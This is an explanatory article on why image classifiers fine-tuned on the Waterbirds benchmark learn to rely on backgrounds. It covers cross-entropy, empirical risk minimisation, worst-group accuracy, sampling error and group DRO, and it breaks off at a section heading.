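# Spurious correlations in fine-tuning pretrained models: the Waterbirds benchmark and why standard losses learn the background

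## Fine-tuning, the average loss and spurious features

Waterbirds is a set of edited photographs that researchers use to study how image classifiers come to rely on the background. Each picture shows a bird pasted onto a landscape, and the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. A network trained in the ordinary way has an average accuracy of about 97%, but it often classifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and the network learns to rely on the background as well as the bird.

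In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds collection and tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on it. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Training had gone very well by the usual measure, with at least 99.9% accuracy on the training pictures even for the worst combination. A rule that used only the background would score about 95% on average but misclassify every bird on the wrong background. The network did better than that, so its answers must depend partly on the bird, but not enough to be reliable when the background is misleading.

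The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) got 98.1% average accuracy and 74.9% worst-case accuracy with the same type of network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-case accuracies of 72.6% and 70.3% for two newer models, CLIP and SigLIP2.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the two parts of a network

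A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. ResNet-50 has about 25 million of them, far too many to set well from the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds alone. Practitioners therefore start with a network that has already been trained on a large general collection, a stage called pretraining. Here that collection is ImageNet, which holds over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then continue training on the small collection for their task, which is called fine-tuning. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence as the standard workflow of modern machine learning. Fine-tuning normally changes all the weights, including those set in pretraining.

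It helps to divide the network into two parts, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. Everything up to the last layer is a feature extractor. It turns the pixels of a picture x into a list of numbers, the features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, which may respond to a beak, a wing shape or a stretch of waves (usually in mixtures that have no simple name). The last layer is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

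f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

The sum f(x) is the score, or logit. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". (Most software keeps one logit for each class, and the difference between the two plays the role of f.)

The correct label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The margin of a picture is y · f(x), the label times the score, which is positive when the model classifies the picture correctly. A score of +4 gives a waterbird a margin of 4 and a landbird a margin of −4.

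On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a picture are close to the sum of the logits for the bird and the logits for the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gull adds 2 to the score, while a water background adds 3 and a land background subtracts 3. A gull over the sea has a margin of 2 + 3 = 5. The same gull in front of bamboo has a margin of 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The network detects the gull equally well in both pictures, but the bamboo outweighs it in the second.

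### What training minimises

Training needs a number for how bad each answer is. For two classes the usual choice is cross-entropy, also called log-loss, which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write in terms of the margin alone:

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

The table gives some values, using the natural logarithm. The last column shows how fast the loss falls as the margin grows.

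| Margin | Loss | Steepness |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A confident mistake produces a high loss, which grows almost in proportion to the size of the mistake. A correct answer still produces a small loss, and widening the margin always lowers it a little more.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moving the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. When each step uses a small random batch of pictures, as is usual, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 and went through the whole training set 300 times. The steepness column shows how much each picture contributes to a step, other things being equal. A picture with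 a margin of 5 has less than a hundredth of the influence of a picture with a margin of −1, so once a network handles most pictures comfortably, its updates depend mainly on the ones it still gets wrong or barely gets right.

Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over all n training pictures:

average loss = (1/n) × the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) over i = 1, …, n

Minimising the average training loss is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. "Risk" is the expected loss on new data, and "empirical" means that it is estimated from the training examples. This estimate relies on the assumption, stated in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. If they do, a low average training loss is a reasonable guide to a low average test loss. It is no longer a reliable guide if the test pictures contain many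 more gulls in forests than the training pictures did.

The loss formula uses pictures and labels but has no term for the background. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give this omission as one reason why ERM produces models that depend on the wrong features. For example, a network that gives every picture a score of zero has an average loss of 0.69. A rule that ignores the bird and scores every water background +2.94 and every land background −2.94 has an average loss of 0.20; 2.94 is the size of score that minimizes the loss for a cue that is right 95% of the time. Using only the background therefore removes about 70% of the loss, and the loss is the only measure of progress that training uses.

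### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, here the bird itself. A spurious feature is a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it, here the background. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a spurious feature. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one background, so Waterbirds has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The two groups in which bird and background match are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training pictures.

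In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that took a causal view. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not carry over to unseen data. In 104, the objection was that the feature was irrelevant to the task. A non-causal correlation can also be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, moonlight and tides don't cause each other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but the brightness of the night would predict the tidal range fairly well. They conclude that spuriousness is seldom a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer intends and expects. Waterbirds is one of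 their cases, because its design assumes that the background has no bearing on what kind of bird is in the picture.

That assumption is a choice about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that if the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on that reversed problem, with the type of background as the label. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. The link between birds and their habitats exists in the world. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake and guesses "duck" will usually be right. Guessing from the habitat is a poor method only for someone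 who needs the right answer about birds in unusual places, or who expects to see many of them.

As the survey notes, the network receives images and labels but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. Using the background may even help when the test data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models fitted by ERM, there is a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the spurious feature, so some dependence can improve performance on data like the training data.

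*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training but not deployment, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. This definition captures the change in conditions well, but Waterbirds does not quite fit it, because the bird's species completely determines the label. Once the species is known, the background adds no information, even in training. Puli and colleagues start from this fact and ask why training produces a network that uses the background at all when the bird alone could bring the loss down to zero.

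There are two broad explanations for why fine-tuned networks use the background. One is that the network can only infer the species imperfectly from pixels, so the background adds information. On that view, using the background is sensible under the training conditions. The other is that the training procedure tends to produce solutions that use the background even when the species can be inferred perfectly from the image. Much of the disagreement over the cause is about how much weight each explanation deserves, which could well differ between datasets.

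### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations of why average cross-entropy leads to the shortcut:

- Averaging over skewed data makes mistakes on rare combinations cheap, because every picture counts equally and the majority groups supply nearly all the pictures.
- Faster learning of strong signals gives the background a head start, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved for a small network on artificial data that such a head start can hold back the learning of the core feature.
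- A preference for wide margins is built into cross-entropy, according to Puli and colleagues, and a network can often reach wide margins with smaller weights by using the background than by using the bird.
- Memorised exceptions take away the pressure to learn the bird, since a large network can fit the few mismatched training pictures one at a time, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue.
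- A badly weighted last layer lets the background dominate the score even though the feature extractor has learned the bird well, which is the conclusion Kirichenko and colleagues drew from their experiments.

All five can be true of the same network. Suppose the background is the stronger signal and the network learns it within the first few passes through the data. The majority pictures then have wide margins, the average loss is already low, and much of the remaining loss comes from the gulls in forests. Further training can fit those gulls through incidental details of each picture without making the network less dependent on the background. The network may have features that describe the bird throughout training, some from pretraining, but give them too little weight in the final sum.

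The explanations disagree in places. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core feature stays suppressed in a network without pretraining when the correlation is extreme, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues find it available in their pretrained networks. Puli and colleagues derive the shortcut for linear models with fewer weights than training examples, so it does not require a surplus of weights. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation fits a given network. If the bird features are already there, refitting the last layer on balanced data may be enough, and that takes minutes. If training has suppressed them, new final weights cannot bring them back, and the remedy has to change the data, the loss or the training of the whole network.

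## How Waterbirds is built and what worst-group accuracy measures

Photographs of waterbirds in forests are rare, so a test set of ordinary photographs would contain too few to measure how well a classifier handles them. Sagawa and colleagues made their own pictures instead, which let them choose how often bird and background match. They used one proportion for training and another for testing.

### From bird photographs to composite pictures

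The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

Sagawa and colleagues first reduced the species to two labels. Waterbirds are the seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and the waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird. They then assigned each bird a water or land background. In the training set, 95% of each class got the matching background and 5% got the other. The water scenes show the ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Finally, they cut out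 each bird with its mask and pasted it onto a scene of the assigned type.

If the mask m is 1 on the bird's pixels and 0 everywhere else, the finished picture is

picture = m × bird photograph + (1 − m) × scene

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use such a mask to split pictures into foreground and background, and assume that the foreground alone determines the label. Waterbirds meets this condition by design, because replacing the lake behind a gull with bamboo cannot change the correct label. The masks also make it possible to remove the background entirely, as Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, did for one version of the test set.

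Some composites contain people or other birds beside the bird that the network is supposed to classify, and Chakraborty and colleagues show misclassified examples. These pictures are hard for reasons that have little to do with water or land, and they will account for some of the errors in any group.

Sagawa and colleagues published both the images and the script that generates them. Anyone can use the script to make variants with other backgrounds or group sizes. Rerunning it does not reproduce the published images exactly, because the random choices differ, so a strict comparison between two papers requires both to use the published copy.

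### Group sizes in the three splits

CUB comes with an official division into training and test photographs, which Sagawa and colleagues kept. They set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to compare training settings before they touch the test set. Chakraborty and colleagues list the resulting group sizes:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
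|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

These numbers are easy to attach to the wrong groups, for example by taking 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The test set provides a quick check because it has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, so landbirds are by far the larger class. Swapping the two classes would mislabel the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, as landbirds on water.

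Bird and background match in 95% of training images, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.3 to 1. Waterbirds on land are rare because they are in the minority in both respects. A network can therefore do badly on this group partly because it has learned to predict "landbird" when the image is unclear, whatever the background.

In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on water and half on land. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1, so these sets, which researchers often call balanced, are balanced only in background. The birds and scenes come from the same collections as in training, so almost the only change from training to testing is that bird and background match 50% of the time instead of 95%.

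### The definition of worst-group accuracy

The accuracy on a group g is the share of its test pictures that the network classifies correctly:

Acc_g = (correct answers in group g) / (pictures in group g)

Worst-group accuracy, or WGA, is the lowest of these. For Waterbirds it is the minimum of four numbers:

WGA = min over g of Acc_g

The evaluator has to know which group each test picture belongs to, but the network receives only the picture.

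Sagawa and colleagues arrive at the measure by asking how badly a model could do if the proportions of the groups changed. Let e_g be the error rate on group g, and let q_g be the share of that group in some future collection of pictures, with the shares adding up to 1. The average error on that collection is

q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + q₄e₄

This is a weighted average of the four error rates, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and it reaches the largest when the collection consists of the worst group alone. The worst-group error is therefore the highest average error that any mixture of the four groups can produce. A network with 90% worst-group accuracy will get at least 90% right on average whether the birds are mostly in their usual habitat, mostly out of it or anywhere in between. (In their derivation Sagawa and colleagues use the expected loss in place of the error rate, which gives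 the quantity that group DRO minimises. The argument is the same.)

The guarantee covers only mixtures of these four groups, so it does not extend to gulls in a desert or to a collection in which all the waterbirds are of one difficult species. Sagawa and colleagues considered a wider guarantee, against every distribution within some distance of the training data, but warned that it can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases. They preferred to use prior knowledge of which correlation is spurious. This requires someone to know about the background problem and label the backgrounds before anyone can measure it.

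### One network, several averages

In slides on their paper, Sagawa and colleagues give the error rates of a network trained by ERM: 0.004 for landbirds on land, 0.21 for landbirds on water, 0.40 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for waterbirds on water. With the training proportions as weights, the average error is

0.730 × 0.004 + 0.038 × 0.21 + 0.012 × 0.40 + 0.220 × 0.05 ≈ 0.027

That is an accuracy of 97.3%. If the four groups were of equal size, the average error would be (0.004 + 0.21 + 0.40 + 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.17, six times as high. Both calculations use the same network, with the same error rate in each group. The table compares the network with a rule that uses only the background.

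| Mixture of pictures | Average error, trained network | Average error, background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Test set as built | 13.3% | 50% |
| Four equal groups | 16.6% | 50% |
| Waterbirds on land only | 40% | 100% |

The background-only rule misclassifies every picture in the minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The trained network beats the rule by only 2.3 percentage points on the training mixture, but by 60 points on pictures of waterbirds on land.

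If the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays as it is in training and a share p of the birds is on the matching background, the trained network's average error is about 25.4% − 23.9% × p. Each drop of ten percentage points in the share of matches adds about 2.4 points of error. The background-only rule has an average error of 1 − p. A classifier that ignored the background would have the same average error at every p. If it misclassified 5% of the pictures in every group, its average error on the training mixture would equal that of the background-only rule and be higher than that of the trained network, but its worst-group accuracy would be 95%.

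On 4,795 new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, the trained network would make about 128 mistakes: 14 on landbirds on land, 39 on landbirds on water, 22 on waterbirds on land and 53 on waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land have the highest error rate but account for only about a sixth of the mistakes. Fixing every mistake in this group would raise average accuracy from 97.3% to 97.8%. Halving the error rate on waterbirds on water, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise it slightly more. Someone who worked only from the average would therefore have little reason to look at waterbirds on land.

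A low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a network relies on the background. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" ignores the background, yet it is right on 77% of the training mixture and has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Measuring the effect of the background requires comparing birds of the same class on different backgrounds. In the slides, moving from water to land raises the error on waterbirds from 5% to 40%, and moving from land to water raises the error on landbirds from 0.4% to 21%. Both differences are large, so the network does depend on the background. But waterbirds also have the higher error rate on matching backgrounds, 5% against 0.4%, which fits a general lean towards "landbird". The worst-group accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing, reflects both problems.

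### What papers mean by average accuracy

Because half of the test birds are on the wrong background, the plain share of correct test answers would be about 87% for this network. The 97.3% in the paper is a different quantity. Sagawa and colleagues measure the accuracy on each test group and then weight the four results by the group shares in training:

average accuracy = 0.730 × Acc(landbirds on land) + 0.038 × Acc(landbirds on water) + 0.012 × Acc(waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × Acc(waterbirds on water)

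This average estimates the network's accuracy on new pictures with the same mixture of groups as the training set, as an ordinary test set would. The same test pictures also give a reliable accuracy figure for each rare group.

Later work has mostly kept the convention. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows it for Waterbirds, and SpuCo, a software package for research on spurious correlations, builds it into its evaluation code. Roder and Schweighofer instead report the unweighted share of correct answers. In some of their experiments, they remove the minority groups from the training set. Weights taken from that set would be zero for both groups, so the average would exclude the pictures that the experiment is about.

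Readers comparing papers need to know which average each one reports. Roder and Schweighofer's ordinary ERM network has a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and an average of 93.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues, with the same type of network, also had 74.9% on the worst group but an average of 98.1%. The 98.1% cannot be a plain average. Even the smallest test groups make up 11% of the test set, so a 25.1% error rate on one of them adds 2.8 points to the plain average error, more than the 1.9 points that an accuracy of 98.1% allows. The two networks may be about equally good, with most of the gap in their averages coming from how the groups are weighted.

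### Sampling error

A group accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of pictures. If the true accuracy is a and the group has n test pictures, the standard error of the estimate is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

For waterbirds on land, with 642 test pictures and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%. Sagawa and colleagues report similar standard errors for an ERM network from a wider search over training settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Its average accuracy was 97.0%, with a standard error of only 0.2 points, because most of the weight in the average falls on landbirds on land, a large group that the network almost always classifies correctly.

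The next table gives the standard error for waterbirds on land in the published sets, and what it would have been if the validation and test sets had kept the training set's 95% match between bird and background.

| Set | Waterbirds on land | Standard error at 60% accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, as published | 642 | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Test, if 95% matched | 64 | 6.1 points | 3.8 points |
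| Validation, as published | 133 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Validation, if 95% matched | 13 | 13.6 points | 8.3 points |

With 64 pictures, the confidence interval around 60% would run from 48% to 72%, too wide to show whether the network did better than chance on this group. The groups could be split evenly only because Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, and they note that they could not do the same for their other datasets. One of these is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Chakraborty and colleagues count only 180 blond men among the 19,962 pictures in its test set. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 points for CelebA's worst group, about twice that for Waterbirds, even though CelebA's test set is more than three times as large.

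The original paper reports 60.0% for ERM, while Chakraborty and colleagues list 76.8%. This difference is far too large to be sampling error, and the two networks had different training settings. Between two of the better methods, with accuracies near 90%, a gap of up to 3 points could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points if the networks' mistakes are independent. The true uncertainty is usually smaller, because both networks see the same test pictures and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Calculating how much smaller requires each network's answers to individual pictures, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

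Many papers report a different kind of uncertainty, the spread over repeated training runs. Roder and Schweighofer trained each model five times and found a spread in worst-group accuracy of 3.3 points for ERM, but only 0.8 points for the second-best method, which averaged 90.7%, more than 2 points below their own. This spread measures how much the result depends on randomness in training. It does not include the uncertainty from testing on these particular 642 waterbirds, since all five runs use the same test pictures. More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from training.

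Taking the minimum also biases worst-group accuracy slightly downward for classifiers that are about equally accurate on all groups. If a classifier's true accuracy were exactly 90% on all four groups, the measured accuracies would scatter around 90%, and the lowest would average about 89%. The bias almost disappears when accuracy on one group is clearly lower than on the others, as with ERM.

### Why the balanced validation set makes tuning easier

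Training has settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the step size, the number of passes through the data and the strength of any penalty on large weights. Researchers try several combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation set. On Waterbirds they commonly compare them by worst-group validation accuracy, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* does. In their benchmark comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used it to choose the penalty strength and to decide when to stop training.

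In an ordinary project, the validation set would be a random sample of the available data, with the same skew. Sagawa and colleagues say that theirs is not, and that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier if it were. They wanted stable settings to compare training methods fairly. That is a good reason for a benchmark, but published results on Waterbirds therefore assume better validation data than most practitioners have.

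Suppose one setting gives a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land and another gives 85%. With 133 validation pictures of that group, the better setting will score higher about nine times in ten. With 13 pictures, it will do so only about two times in three (counting a tie as half). A single picture then changes the measured accuracy by almost 8 points. Trying more settings makes it more likely that one of them comes first by luck.

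A balanced validation set helps even researchers who never look at the group labels. The background-only rule would score 95% on a validation set with the training proportions, close to the best networks, but it scores only 50% on the published set, so anyone who selects by plain accuracy will reject it. Roder and Schweighofer use plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training because they want to avoid using information about the background. They still use some of that information on the published split, since half of its pictures show a bird against the wrong background. Chakraborty and colleagues use a weighted average to decide when to stop ERM training, which removes much of this help if the weights are the training proportions.

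Methods that refit the last layer on held-out pictures benefit most directly. The procedure that Chakraborty and colleagues describe cuts each group down to the size of the smallest, then fits the last layer on the remaining pictures. The published validation set leaves 133 pictures per group, or 532 in all. A validation set of the same size but with the training set's skew would leave 13 per group, or 52 in all, to fit the weights on the roughly 2,000 features that a ResNet-50 produces.

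## The view that averaging over a skewed dataset is the cause

Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a bird on the wrong background, so the 4,555 matched pictures dominate the average loss. A change to the network that lowers the loss on each matched picture by 0.01 reduces the average even if it raises the loss on each mismatched picture by 0.18. A network that cannot fit every picture therefore achieves the lowest average loss by making its mistakes on the mismatched pictures. On this view, training has worked as intended. It has minimised the average loss for a distribution in which gulls are rarely in forests, but the test set comes from a different distribution.

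### When the best classifier uses the background

The argument is strongest for pictures in which the bird is hard to identify. Suppose a branch hides half of a bird, and the visible traits are ten times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. The background is land. In the training set, 95% of landbirds but only 5% of waterbirds are on land, so a land background is 19 times as likely for a landbird. Leaving class frequencies aside, the odds that the bird is a waterbird are

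10 × 1/19 ≈ 0.53

This is a probability of about 34% for "waterbird", so "landbird" is the better answer even though the bird looks more like a waterbird. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence is valid if, within each class, the choice of background was independent of the bird's appearance. Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common in training, which lowers the probability to about 14%. With both factors included, the appearance of a bird on land has to favour "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1 for that to be the better answer.

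The score that minimises cross-entropy is the logarithm of these odds, so the factors add instead of multiplying. Ignoring class frequencies, the visible traits add 2.30 to the score and the land background subtracts 2.94, for a total of −0.64.

Suppose 1,100 birds have these traits, 1,000 of them waterbirds and 100 landbirds. Answering "waterbird" every time produces 100 mistakes on any mixture of backgrounds. Following the background produces 55 mistakes under the training conditions, where 95% of the birds are on the matching background, but 550 under the test conditions, where half of them are.

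Puli and colleagues reject this explanation for Waterbirds but accept it for tasks in which the core feature predicts the label imperfectly. In those tasks, the best possible classifier for the training distribution uses both the core feature and the spurious one, and ERM is designed to find that classifier.

### How group DRO works

If the average is the problem, replacing it should help. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

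worst-group loss = max over g of (average loss on the training pictures in group g)

The 56 waterbirds on land can now determine the whole objective. The method requires a group label for every training picture but not for test pictures.

An earlier algorithm updated the network on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight for each group, with the four weights adding up to 1, and their algorithm repeats these steps:

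1. Choose one of the groups at random, with equal probability, and draw a picture from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the four weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the picture, scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and η is 0.1, the value Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues used in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). A waterbird on land with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, which raises its group's weight to 0.34, or 0.31 after rescaling. A picture with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.05 and barely changes its group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until their losses fall. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches of pictures, and the extra work adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that, for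 convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not apply to them.

### The experiments on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO in experiments posted in 2019 and published in 2020. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 under three conditions. The standard one was 300 epochs (passes through the training set) with the usual penalty on large weights, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, with λ = 0.0001. In the second, they raised λ to 1.0, so that the network could no longer fit every picture. In the third, they stopped after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

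| Conditions | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, 300 epochs | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

All six networks had an average test accuracy between 93% and 98%. (After one epoch, group DRO's accuracy is higher on the test set than in training, probably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the epoch.)

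The lower two rows are the best evidence for the view. When the network cannot fit all the training examples, ERM has low accuracy on the smallest groups. After one epoch, it reaches 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the results of a rule that uses only the background. Group DRO starts from the same pretrained network and uses the same pictures and penalty, but its worst-group accuracy is 63 points higher with the strong penalty and 79 points higher after one epoch. The network and the penalty therefore allow much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM reaches.

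Sagawa and colleagues conclude that regularised ERM trades worst-group accuracy for average accuracy, which is true of the one-epoch networks but not of the strongly penalised ones. With the strong penalty, group DRO had higher average accuracy than ERM as well as higher worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy was 99.1% against 97.6% in training and 96.6% against 95.7% on the test set. This can happen because ERM minimises loss plus penalty, not the number of mistakes.

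Even with the strong penalty, group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a correction to each group's loss:

adjusted loss of group g = average loss on group g + C/√n_g

n_g is the number of training pictures in the group, and C is a constant the researcher tunes. With C = 2, the correction is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then has to bring the loss on the small group about 0.23 below the loss on the large one before the two count equally. The correction raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the correction was too large, and the model did worse on the larger groups. The same correction would have no effect in ERM, since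 it would only add a constant to the average loss.

A wider search over training settings gave 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO, though group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training with, on average, equal numbers of pictures drawn from each group. This reached 88.0%, which strongly supports the view because it keeps the average loss and changes only the proportions. Later figures for group DRO vary. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6%, while Roder and Schweighofer got 82.2%, seven points above their ERM network.

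### Why ERM baselines differ so much

How large a problem group DRO appears to solve depends on the ERM result it is compared with. Published ERM results on Waterbirds range from 6.7% to 85.5% with the same type of network. The highest comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained each combination five times.

Training length accounts for part of the range. Networks trained for only one epoch have learned little beyond the background. The best ERM setting that Idrissi and colleagues found ran for about 257 epochs with batches of four images. That is roughly 310,000 weight updates, compared with about 11,000 in the standard runs of Sagawa and colleagues.

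The fall from 60.0% to 21.3% suggests that the weight penalty also matters, but the two runs also used different learning rates. Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate, the size of each gradient step, from 0.001 to 0.00001 to keep training stable under the strong penalty. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that the learning rate by itself changed accuracy on balanced test data by up to about 50% across several datasets with spurious features. Higher rates generally gave better results until training broke down, and the researchers report a similar pattern on Waterbirds with a different type of network.

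Their explanation complicates the claim that the majority dominates the average. Large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature, so it makes confident mistakes on mismatched examples. If matched pictures have margins of 5 and mismatched ones −5, one mismatched picture has about 150 times the influence of a matched one on the next step, even though both have equal weight in the average. Matched pictures outnumber mismatched ones 19 to 1, but the mismatched pictures together still have about eight times the influence.

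The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network that researchers test, can matter as much as training. Idrissi and colleagues chose both settings and checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over four datasets. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 methods, selects networks without group labels, using accuracy on the worse of the two classes. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three training runs, so the baseline varies noticeably by chance. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, so even its ERM baseline, which minimises the average loss in training, uses group labels in selection.

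Another difference is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) lists 80.7% for ERM with augmentation and 63.7% without. The lower figure was probably copied from Sagawa and colleagues, since it matches their result, including the standard error. Other differences in settings may therefore account for some of the gap.

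| Source | ERM training and selection | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard penalty, 300 epochs | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Search, selection by worst group | 63.7% |
| *Change is Hard* | Search, selection by worst class | 69.1% |
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* | Search, with augmentation | 80.7% |
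| Idrissi and colleagues | Search, small batches, selection by worst group | 85.5% |

With the tuning that Idrissi and colleagues used, the training objective hardly matters on Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs, so its lead of 1.6 points over ERM could be chance. Cutting every group to 56 pictures and training on the remaining 224 gave 89.1%. The network did better with less than 5% of the data, which supports the view that skew is harmful, but the gain over ERM was under four points.

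These results also depend on the balanced validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026) argue in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that tuning on such sets overstates how robust a method would be in practice. Because earlier work reported that well-tuned ERM was surprisingly robust, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) requires that ERM clearly fail on a benchmark before the benchmark is used to compare remedies.

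### The objection that the bird alone is enough

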